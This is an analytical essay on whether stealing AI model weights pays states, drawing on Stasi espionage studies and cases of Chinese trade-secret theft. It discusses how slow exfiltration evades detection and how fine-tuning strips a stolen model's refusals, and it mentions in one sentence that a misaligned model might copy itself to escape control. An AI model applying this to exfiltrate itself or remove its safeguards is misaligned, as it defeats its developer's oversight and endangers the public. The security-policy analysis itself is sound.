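From 1980 the Stasi graded the information it received. It rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable", but these account for most of the measurable benefit. Each had an estimated effect more than seventy times the average for all items. The two middle grades covered 90 per cent of the graded items and had no significant effect, though items with low grades also seemed to help a little. The Stasi had graded only 40 per cent of the items, and the economists filled in many of the missing grades from each informant's average. Still, the number of documents a spy service steals is a poor guide to what it has gained.

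The effect of stolen information also depended on the recipient, and was largest where East Germany was closest to West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by how far East Germany lagged behind. An extra item per million euros of output had an effect of −0.388 in the group with the smallest gap, −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two, and −0.032 in the group with the largest gap, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

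They attribute this to absorptive capacity, the skills, equipment and organisation needed to use knowledge taken from others. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a company's own research produces inventions and also teaches staff to understand what other companies are doing. For example, an engineer who has tried and failed to etch a circuit can tell which page of a rival's manual contains the answer, while someone who has never etched one may not know what the manual is about.

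East German espionage reduced the research that made it useful, which is a problem for a state that hopes to replace research with theft. An extra item of intelligence per million euros of output cut later patent applications in the same industry by more than a third of the average rate. The Stasi counted the reduced research spending as a benefit and estimated that it had saved the economy 75 million East German marks.

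The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying the Stasi's databases, thinks that its technology theft ultimately failed. She argues that the secrecy of espionage conflicted with the openness that science needs, and that easy access to other people's results discouraged East Germany from investing in its own. She accepts that the theft had early successes. By 1970, East German engineers had reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, a leading mainframe of the 1960s. The one-megabit chip was much harder and required far more spying and embargoed equipment. She told *Science*, in an interview that OODA Loop excerpts, that "maybe they caught up a little bit" but "the whole computing thing" was a fiasco.

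Another historian, Zatlin, is sceptical for a different reason. In *Out of Sight*, he follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, and argues that the Stasi separated observing from interpreting what its agents had seen.

According to Georgia Tech, where Macrakis taught, she said of the productivity study that the economists had "basically quantified" what she had already done qualitatively. Her findings and the study's are compatible because stolen technology could make East German factories more productive than they would otherwise have been and still fail to make the country a leader in computing. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, West Germany's lead grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989. The June 2017 simulation suggests that it would have reached 562 per cent without espionage.

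### The 500-to-1 return

ITIF also reports that an €11 million East German espionage programme produced €5.8 billion in economic gains, a return of more than 500 to 1. No ordinary research programme comes near that return, so the cost figure needs checking.

The €11 million figure for the annual operational budget of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch appears to come from Werner Großmann, the branch's last head. He told a German parliamentary committee in the 1990s that this budget had been about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks at the end of the 1980s. That comes to €11 million at the unofficial exchange rate of 4.4 to 1, adjusted for inflation.

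An operational budget probably covers payments to agents, travel and equipment, but it may well leave out the salaries of full-time staff. It also excludes the cost of turning stolen documents into working products, which required engineers to study the material, adapt it to East German machines and build prototypes. The productivity figures may already reflect some of this cost, because they count a company's engineers as part of its workforce, but they would not reflect spending at separate research institutes. The budget also excludes the embargoed machinery that the chip programme needed, and it covers only one year, while that year's gain depended on two decades of recruiting agents and collecting information. In one respect the budget overstates the cost of industrial espionage, because it also paid for political and military spying.

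The estimate of the benefit is just as uncertain. The Stasi itself put the benefit in the late 1980s at a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year, or about 340 million West German marks at the unofficial rate. Dividing that by the same budget gives a return of about 20 to 1. With the American Economic Association's €10 billion, the return would be about 900 to 1.

If the benefit was €5.8 billion, the programme would have paid for itself even at a hundred times the stated cost. On the Stasi's estimate, a cost twenty times the stated figure would have eliminated the profit. The thefts therefore probably paid for themselves, but nobody knows how large the profit was, and the ratio of 500 to 1 is too uncertain to use in budgeting.

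### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Stolen technology is harder to use in weapons than in ordinary industry. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built big-gun battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Gilli and Gilli found that China was still struggling to match American stealth fighters with its J-20, even though it had far more foreign investment and trade to learn from than Germany had, as well as extensive cyber espionage.

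The Gillis give two reasons for the difference. An imitator now needs a much more advanced industrial base than it did a century ago, and much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through experience and never write it down. Thousands of engineers and technicians each hold a small part of it, so a spy can't obtain it by copying files or recruiting one expert. Tacit knowledge also mattered around 1800, when American industrial spies in Britain looked for skilled workers as well as machines, because somebody had to run and maintain the machines.

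Small errors are also more dangerous in a modern weapon. In an interview with Gady, of *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli listed impurities in turbine blades, slight variations in the chemistry of rubber seals and even the wrong water for rinsing new welds. A perfect copy of one part can corrode because of the metal in the part next to it. A copier who gets 99.9 per cent of critical details right can expect about one fault in an aircraft with 1,000 such details and about ten in an aircraft with 10,000. Engineers must find each fault through tests that may destroy an engine. Gilli said that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

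Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, and their response appeared with the Gillis' answer in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*. The objection the Gillis heard most often from political scientists was that a state with enough political will can find a way. They replied that will can't replace experience. Gady raised the more practical objection that China can threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier with missiles that cost about a million dollars each, so it may not need to match American weapons. Mauro Gilli answered that China was also building carriers and fighters, which suggests that it doesn't consider missiles sufficient.

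Gady's objection seems stronger, because the value of a stolen design depends on what the thief wants to do with it. A copy that falls short of the original may still be much better than the weapon it replaces. The Gillis' argument is also hard to test. They accept that some countries may catch up with time, so a working Chinese engine wouldn't refute their argument unless theft had clearly sped up its development. Two cases also can't establish how much imitation costs across all weapons.

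Their argument is consistent with the East German results, because theft can raise average productivity across an economy without enabling it to build the most advanced machines. A polyester plant that adopts half of a better process may still produce somewhat more, but a jet engine may fail if it has only half of the right blade coating. How far this applies to model weights depends on how much of the necessary know-how is contained in the weights file.

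### What China has gained

Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 more recent, publicly disclosed attempts to steal secrets from American companies, mostly for the benefit of China. They compared each target with other companies in its industry. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies targeted in failed attempts had no such decline, which suggests that the thefts caused it.

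The evidence on trade is more important for judging what the thief gained. Ten years after the first theft in an industry, American exports in it had fallen by 60 per cent. Chinese exports did not replace them, since they fell at first and later recovered with no net gain. Worldwide exports in the targeted industries fell by 10 per cent. Taken at face value, these results mean that China did a great deal of harm and gained little.

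That conclusion is less secure than the one about the victims. When Kao and Tadepalli repeated the trade analysis on failed attempts, American exports didn't fall, as expected, but Chinese exports rose. Failed attempts can't have caused that rise, so something else must have been changing in those industries, and it could have distorted the results for successful thefts too.

Export figures also leave out many of the benefits a state might want. A company could use a stolen design to replace imports or supply the domestic market, and an army could use it without selling anything. About 88 per cent of the targeted industries make products with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47 per cent of all industries. The sample includes only thefts that became public. Companies caught stealing may face lawsuits and wary foreign customers, so they probably gain less than companies that were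 never caught.

In the two studies, West German productivity hardly suffered from the Stasi's thefts, while the American victims lost a large part of their revenue. The most likely reason is that East and West German companies sold in mostly separate markets, whereas Chinese and American companies often compete for the same buyers. A stolen process could therefore help an East German factory without taking customers from a West German one. This makes the East German results a poor basis for estimating what victims lose today, although a 2018 report relied heavily on them to estimate that cyber theft cost the European Union up to €60 billion.

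### When theft paid

Theft brought the largest gains when the recipient could already do most of the work, as in the East German industries closest to the technological frontier. Recipients without that ability could also gain when the stolen asset needed little interpretation. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China. The worms produced silk naturally, and it became one of the Byzantine Empire's most profitable goods. More recently, a manager at the Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, passed the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor. The competitor needed almost no skill to exploit it and used it to undercut Orbit.

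Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage had similar effects in East German industries that imported relatively little and in those that imported more, even though theft should be more valuable when a state can't buy what it needs. They suggest that stolen knowledge was sometimes more useful alongside imported equipment, which would offset the greater value of theft to industries with few other sources. All of East German industry was under some form of embargo, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about countries that can trade freely. Such a country can learn from suppliers, foreign investors and licensed technology, so stealing probably adds less.

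Stolen knowledge has to stay valuable long enough for the thief to use it. Kao and Tadepalli found that victims lost the most revenue in industries that spent relatively little on research, where an established technology can earn money for years. In a fast-moving industry, the owner may replace the technology before a copy reaches the market. Carl Zeiss Jena waited about a year and a half for the first deliveries on the one-megabit chip, and its engineers still had to learn how to make it.

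A state that relies on theft must also be able to keep stealing. "It's a way to keep up," Meyersson told *Science*, but "not a strategy to become a world leader". After German unification in 1990, East German companies had to compete with Western companies with decades of research experience, and they had just lost their main source of new technology.

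## How model weights differ from other secrets

Byzantine silk growers needed no stolen manuals because the silkworms did the work, while East German engineers spent years on documents about a one-megabit chip. Writers on AI security usually place model weights near the silkworms. Their argument has six premises, though few writers state them all:

1. The file is the working product and not a blueprint for one.
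2. Copying it costs almost nothing, and the victim keeps the original.
3. Using it takes little tacit skill.
4. The thief has the chips and the tasks to put it to valuable use.
5. The thief's best alternative is much worse, and stays worse for long enough to matter.
6. The operation and the likely punishment cost less than the gain.

Premises 4 to 6 depend on which state steals the weights and when. Whether the weights are complete, easy to copy and easy to use depends mostly on the file itself, so if these properties hold for one state, they should hold for almost any other.

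### The file as a finished product

RAND (2024) studied the protection of weights rather than code or training data, largely because weights combine the results of all the computing power, data and improved algorithms that went into training. Reproducing the weights requires all three, but someone who already has them needs only the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model.

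RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that rate, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for about 12 trillion words of output. Prices for the largest models can be higher now. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, costs 1.5 cents per thousand tokens of output, but $78 million would still buy nearly 4 trillion words.

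The weights are useless without the architecture. In the estate agent's rule for house prices, a thief who has *a* and *b* must also know that *a* multiplies the floor area. Banerjee assumes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a stolen file would reveal the architecture. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks that a thief can't always work all of it out. For example, almost every layer of Kimi K3 contains 896 groups of weights called experts, and the model picks 16 of them for each token. A thief could see the 896 groups in the file, but the number 16 is a separate setting. This is probably a small obstacle for a state. RAND considers an architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees need to know.

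A recipe for making memory chips is much further from a finished product than model weights are. South Korean prosecutors allege that the Chinese chipmaker CXMT hired Samsung engineers to obtain one. According to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026), the recipe lists roughly 600 manufacturing steps, and Samsung spent five years and well over a billion dollars working them out. Yang of Reuters reported in December 2025 that, according to the prosecutors, a researcher leaving Samsung copied hundreds of steps by hand, and CXMT then had to adjust them to its own equipment and check that they worked. CXMT declined to comment.

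Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes an alleged plan to get Samsung's recipe by September 2016 and start making wafers by August 2018. Prosecutors say production began in 2023. If both dates refer to the same generation of chip, which seems likely, CXMT was roughly five years late. The theft may still have been very profitable, as CXMT is now China's largest DRAM maker. But CXMT needed a factory, former Samsung staff and years of work to turn the recipe into chips.

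The value of a drug's formula depends on the type of drug. Most pills contain small molecules, which a competitor can identify and make without knowing the original manufacturer's process. Vaccines and other biologics are harder to copy because small changes in production can alter the product. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* quotes the view that for vaccines "a manufacturing process is a product". *Accelerating biosimilar market access* (Tu, Goode et al., 2025) puts the typical cost of copying a small-molecule drug at $3 million over about three years, and of copying a biologic at more than $150 million over more than eight. Clinical trials account for part of the difference, so the figures exaggerate the technical gap. But *From lab to mass production* found that patents on mRNA vaccines typically explain how to make them in a laboratory, while most of the knowledge needed for mass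 production is unwritten.

A model file is closer to the small molecule, but it lacks the web access and other tools that an AI company's customers also get. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that the model scored 43.5 per cent unaided and 56 per cent with general tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. A thief with only the weights would therefore get a considerably weaker system.

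But the tools don't have to come from the developer. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on the DeepSWE programming test with Moonshot's own agent software, which lets the model read files and run commands, and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's agent software than with Moonshot's. These results cover only one model, and a thief might lose more performance if the developer had trained a stolen model to rely on private tools.

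The developer's maintenance is harder for a thief to replace. When the developer finds a fault in its model, it can fix it for every customer at once, but the thief has to find and fix the same fault alone.

### Copying and file size

Further copies of a stolen model cost little more than the disks that hold them, and nobody can recall them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly two. It cites reports of leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, neither of which describes theft by a state. Chip recipes and aircraft plans are also cheap to copy, and their owners also keep the originals after a theft.

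The first copy is the difficult one, because the file is so large. Its size is

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

where the parameters are the individual weights. Suppose that a model has one trillion of them. At two bytes each, the file takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. Developers often round the numbers to save memory, and at half a byte each the same model takes up 0.5 terabytes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses a half-byte format, which gives 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual size as 1.56 terabytes. The difference probably comes from extra numbers that the format needs for scaling and from parts of the model that Moonshot rounded less.

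The Samsung researcher allegedly copied out the chip recipe by hand, but no employee could do that with such a file. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, imagines someone writing down one weight per second. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about 32,000 years. An employee can, however, memorize a research idea and leave with it.

An unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second would carry a 2-terabyte file of model weights in about four and a half hours. Size is therefore a serious barrier only if the developer limits and monitors the data leaving its servers. Suppose an intruder sends out 20 gigabytes a day to avoid attention, and the defenders have a 2 per cent chance of noticing on any given day. The whole file takes 100 days, and the chance of finishing undetected is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. If the file were a tenth of the size, the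 transfer would take ten days and the chance would rise to 82 per cent.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression could shorten the theft of a model's weights from months to days, so their large size protects them less than it once seemed to. Its main experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and the results may not carry over.

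Part of a model is worth very little. Text passes through each layer in turn, so a copy missing several layers will usually produce nonsense. Brown and colleagues also assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one. A thief caught halfway through copying a model has little except clues about its architecture, whereas the first 300 steps of a 600-step chip recipe may still be useful. A copy of the whole model with rounded weights is much more useful than an exact copy of half, since rounding usually does little harm.

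How the developer uses the model also affects how well it can protect the file. A government can keep aircraft plans on a network with no outside connection, but a company that sells access to a model has to keep it online. But customers and most employees need only the model's answers, so the company can let them use the model without letting them read the file. RAND and Brundage both think this makes weights easier to protect than other research material.

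### The skill needed to run a stolen model

Gilli and Gilli's point about unwritten knowledge applies less to AI models than to aircraft, because much of the skill is already in the weights. Nevo accepts that a thief needs some understanding of machine learning, but calls this and the other requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

Running a stolen model still takes considerable work. A 1.56-terabyte file doesn't fit on one AI chip. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, the state needs at least eight to load the model, and more memory for the text being processed. Serving software has to divide the calculations among the chips, and engineers may have to rewrite it if the developer used a different maker's hardware. They also have to make it efficient. If they get half as many answers per chip as the developer does, the state needs twice as many chips to match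 the developer's output, which is a serious handicap if chips are scarce.

The release of Kimi K3 suggests that experienced outsiders can get a model running quickly. When Willison reported the release on 27 July 2026, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and most charged the same as Moonshot. This doesn't prove that a thief could do it as fast. Moonshot may be one of the seven, and others may have had the file early. All of them could use published instructions and compatible software, and their business was running other people's models.

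*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, and concludes that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Nevo's description seems fair for a state with its own AI companies, whose engineers run and retrain large models every day, but too optimistic for a state that would have to hire its first such team after the theft.

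Running a model also doesn't teach anyone how to train the next one. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little beyond the architecture. A model trained on the developer's internal documents may be an exception, because a thief might be able to get some of the documents' contents by asking it questions.

### Safeguards that a thief can remove

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. This training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's abilities. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove the refusals but leave most of the abilities in place. Tse and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident when someone retrains a model on harmless data.

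Other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so a thief never receives them. These include filters on questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and the ability to close an account. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to use safeguards.

Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder for a thief to restore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to later training on that material as models with safeguards added after pre-training. A state with its own biologists and documents could presumably still supply the missing knowledge, but that would take work the theft was meant to save.

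Removable safeguards make stolen weights more valuable than paid access to the same model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model as a precaution. When Moonshot tested it on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, it did so on 35 per cent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. A state that stole the weights could run the model without this precaution and without Anthropic seeing its requests. But a state can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model and run it in private, so removable safeguards don't increase its gain from theft if its best alternative is an open-weight model.

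### Weights, plans, recipes and keys

Like model weights, a cryptographic key is complete, in that it works immediately for whoever holds it. But a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so a 2-terabyte model is about 60 billion times larger. A key is also valuable only while some system accepts it, and an owner who notices the theft can usually make the stolen key useless by replacing it. The owner of stolen weights has no similar way to disable the thief's copy.

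Brundage cites private keys as evidence that companies can protect weights. Some of the keys behind internet security would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them without seeing them. Weights are harder to protect with hardware, however, because a key fits inside a single tamper-resistant device, while a large model in use is spread over many chips. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important projects in the field, and describes it as something engineers still have to design and build.

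A thief can copy all five of the assets below without depriving the owner of them, but they differ in other ways.

| Stolen asset | Does it work as taken? | What else the thief needs | Value of half of it | Can the owner cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, on suitable chips | Chips, serving software, engineers | Very little | No |
| Fighter jet's plans | No | Factories, materials, thousands of specialists | Often some | No |
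| Chip factory's process recipe | No | A factory, engineers to adapt the steps | Often some | No |
| Drug formula | No | A chemical plant; for a biologic, the process too | Little | No, though patents can block sales |
| Cryptographic key | Yes | Access to a system that accepts it | Very little | Usually, by replacing it |

### What weights share with ordinary software

Model weights are complete, easy to copy and easy to use, which sets them apart from aircraft plans but not from other software. A pirated computer game has most of the properties that make weights attractive. It is a finished product, copies cost almost nothing, the publisher can't recall them, and players don't need to know how to program. Pirates also remove copy protection, much as a thief can remove a model's refusals.

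Model weights can do a wider range of work than most stolen software, such as an accounting program. A stolen frontier model can write programs, translate documents and analyse data, which a state would otherwise need several kinds of skilled staff to do. Weights are also easier to adapt. Changing an ordinary program without its source code requires first working out how it operates, whereas the holder of a model can train it on new examples without understanding what any particular weight does.

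Model weights are less attractive to steal than most software because each copy is expensive to run. A pirated game runs on a home computer, but a state that steals a frontier model can run only as many copies as it has chips for.

Weights are also difficult to inspect for anything the developer may have hidden in them. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to recognise a stolen copy that someone had published or offered for sale. The developer couldn't test a copy that a state kept private, but the state would have trouble ruling out other hidden behaviour before trusting the model with sensitive work.

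## What a state could do with a stolen model

What a state can do with a stolen model depends partly on how much compute it has, because some uses need far more answers than others. An intelligence service might ask the model a few thousand questions a day, while a company selling access to it to the public might have to answer billions.

Market prices give a rough idea of the differences. *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The table below applies those prices to five uses. The hacking figure is the number of tokens per attempt in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other quantities are guesses.

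| Use | Assumed amount of work | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into one network | 100 million tokens per attempt | Up to $1,000 per attempt |
| Reading selected messages | 10 million a day, 300 tokens each | $6,000 a day |
| Programming for AI researchers | 1,000 people, 100 million tokens a day each | Up to $1 million a day, plus experiments |
| Reading most of a country's messages | 10 billion a day, 300 tokens each | $6 million a day |
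| Selling access to the public | 100 million users, 10,000 tokens a day each | Up to $10 million a day |

A thief's costs would differ, because OpenAI's prices include any profit it makes and a thief's software might use the chips less efficiently. But serving the public would still cost more than a thousand times as much per day as reading selected messages.

Mass surveillance, which Banerjee names as a possible misuse of a stolen model, costs nearly as much as a public service. A state would probably use a small model to sort the messages and use the stolen one only on the few that looked important. The cheapest OpenAI model on the same list, gpt-oss-20b, could process all 10 billion messages for about $90,000 a day. OpenAI has published its weights, so a state wouldn't need to steal them.

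### Selling access

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling a stolen model to the public, because it has too few chips and lacks OpenAI's economies of scale. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A thief would gain little from having no training costs to recover. The developer has already spent that money, so in a price war it could cut its price almost to the cost of running the model, which would be lower for the developer than for the thief.

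Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale. Even then, he expects the developer to release its own copy and win the customers back, though he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might delay it. A public sale would also reveal the theft and invite punishment.

The argument fits Russia better than China, which already has companies that sell AI models abroad. But those companies have their own models, so they would gain less from a stolen one. Their market is also fairly small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

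A thief could instead sell the file to another government, which would use its own chips. Banerjee thinks some might pay more than $100 million, but doubts the weights are worth that much when open-weight models are close behind. He also assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested. The first buyer could also resell the file and undercut the thief.

The rest of Banerjee's list mostly concerns thieves other than states. Activists might publish the weights for ideological reasons, and a misaligned model might copy itself to other computers to escape its developer's control. Banerjee argues that a government has little reason to publish a stolen model, because admitting to the theft would harm its relations with other countries.

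### Ord's argument about running costs

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that weights are less worth stealing when a model's abilities depend on heavy inference (*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, 2025). A developer can make a model more capable by spending more compute on training, which it does once, or by letting the model use more compute for each answer, for example to write a longer chain of reasoning. A thief gets the extra training without paying for it, but has to pay for the extra inference on every task.

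Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective gain = training gain + 0.7 × inference gain

where each gain is a number of factors of ten. If a developer runs a model with 100 times the usual inference, that is two factors of ten, and the model performs as if it had 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much training compute. A thief with the same weights who can afford only ten times the usual inference gets the equivalent of about five times the training compute. The difference could be large in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as outsiders do.

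Ord then supposes that training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while inference grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would save only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, which he says has been falling about fourfold a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so after two years the saving would be about $5 million. If the thief used the model as widely as the leading companies use theirs, running it would cost far more than the theft saved. The thief would also be able to run fewer copies at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many.

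The assumption about training is doubtful. Ord based it on reports from late 2024 that larger training runs had given disappointing results, and he accepted that training might keep growing, but more slowly. He also described a way for developers to use inference during training. DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero search through thousands of possible Go moves, then trained it to predict what the search would find, and repeated the process with the improved model. If a language model learns in a similar way, its weights contain the results of much inference that a thief does not have to pay for.

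Running costs also matter less when compared with those of the thief's best alternative, because a state that uses its own model or an open-weight one has to pay for inference too. If the stolen model and the alternative cost the same to run, the running cost cancels out of *V* − *A*, and the gain is the difference in what the two can do with the same chips. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for a state that has few chips, or whose alternative is much cheaper to run.

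Better chips and software lower the cost of running a stolen model, but a thief has limited time to benefit because the model is valuable only until the thief's alternatives catch up. A cost that halves every year falls by less than a third in six months. A memory shortage could also slow the decline, since the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that high-bandwidth memory is becoming a binding constraint as models grow.

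Some valuable uses of a stolen model need only a few running copies. Ord's claim about total cost applies to a thief who uses the model on roughly the scale of the leading companies. He also points out that a user can choose how much inference each task gets, perhaps 1,000 times the normal amount for a hard mathematical problem and the normal amount for an easy one. A state with a hundred very important problems could give each of them that much extra inference even if it could never serve the model to the public.

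### Spying, hacking and weapons research

Analysts use Nvidia's H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, as a standard unit of compute. A state would need 20 H100s to load a model the size of Kimi K3, and perhaps 32 to run it comfortably. A state with 3,200 H100s could therefore run 100 copies, each handling many requests at once.

Hacking takes little compute per target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects AISI tests in which models must complete a long chain of steps to attack a simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these tests, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. If every attempt used 100 million tokens at $10 per million, a success would cost about $3,300 on average. Even at ten times that price, a government could afford many attempts.

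Intelligence analysis is similar if analysts choose what the model reads. It also doesn't need quick replies, so a state could use data centres that are too remote or too slow for commercial customers. Weapons research is more likely to be short of laboratories and test sites than chips. A laboratory that can test 20 designs a month has little use for a model that proposes 20,000, although a better model might pick a better 20. The gain also depends on the subject. Ord thinks extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and some mathematics.

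Armed forces are already finding uses for AI models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, which found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts are evidence of military demand for AI models, but not necessarily for stolen weights, since DeepSeek publishes its models.

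### Faster AI research

Using a stolen model to speed up AI research takes more compute than most spying, because the researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running the model. The benefit depends on how much of their work it can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated how far coding agents had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. One of its formulas is

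increase in output = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the factor by which code output has grown and *β* is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. If they spent half their time on it and now produce eight times as much code, their output is 8^0.5, or 2.83, times what it was. It doesn't rise eightfold because they still have to do the rest of the job.

A stolen model should be compared with the coding agents the thief already has. Suppose the thief's own model multiplies code output by five and the stolen one by eight. Its researchers' output would rise from 2.24 to 2.83 times what it would be without AI, a gain of 26 per cent. Comparing the stolen model with no AI would suggest a gain of 183 per cent.

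The improvement could disappear if chips are scarce. Suppose that progress is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers' output and the number of chips available for experiments. If the stolen model multiplies researchers' output by 1.26 but running it takes up a fifth of those chips, progress changes by a factor of √(1.26 × 0.8), which is almost exactly 1. A state would benefit more if it had plenty of chips or if its own model was much worse than the stolen one.

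### Which states have the chips

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag 2025), a Federal Reserve note, puts the US share of high-end capacity at about 74 per cent, China's at 14 per cent and the European Union's at 4.8 per cent. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Haag calls the Chinese figures unreliable, partly because smuggling and secrecy hide some of the chips.

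Epoch AI's newer estimates, published in October 2026 and based on customs records and domestic production, put 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The lower Chinese share doesn't necessarily mean that China has fallen behind since 2025, because the two sources count different things.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's compute, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI says American export controls generally permit. But a state that ran a stolen model on rented chips would have to put the weights on someone else's servers, where the owner or a foreign intelligence service might find them.

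China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These shortages would prevent China from serving the whole world with a stolen model, but would hardly affect an intelligence service. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the total is about 2 million. One per cent of that could run about 600 copies of the model at 32 chips each. This estimate is rough because H100-equivalents measure calculating speed, not memory. China may also have spare capacity. Haag cites local reports from March 2025 that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were idle,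 partly because rural data centres responded too slowly for customers, which would matter much less for reading captured documents.

Smaller states could run a stolen model too. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A state with only 0.05 per cent of that would have about 8,500, enough to run more than 250 copies of the model. That might be plenty for its spies, but a serious AI research programme would need far more.

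### Why an unreleased model may be worth more

A state can often buy access to a released model or train its own model on the released model's answers. It can do neither with an unreleased model, so its best alternative to theft is worse. Theft also gives the state the model before release. If open-weight models take a year to match a newly released model, a state that stole it three months before release would be 15 months ahead of open-weight models and three months ahead of customers with access to the released model.

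Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that can speed up AI research. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI has a model that makes its research five times as fast, and a country that is behind in AI steals it and gets the same speedup. He thinks this would make it much easier for that country to overtake its rivals.

A stolen model would help a state keep up with the company it stole from, but getting ahead would be harder. Suppose that OpenAI makes five months' worth of ordinary progress every month and the state makes two, so the state falls behind by another three months' worth each month. With the stolen model, the state might also make five, and the gap would stop growing. But OpenAI would still have the model, so the state would need more chips, better researchers or further thefts to overtake it.

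An unfinished model may also be much weaker than the finished one. Epoch AI found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to other organisations in April was much better. A thief who took the early version would have had little advantage in hacking over a state that could use GPT-5.5 without restrictions.

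### Mythos Preview and hacking

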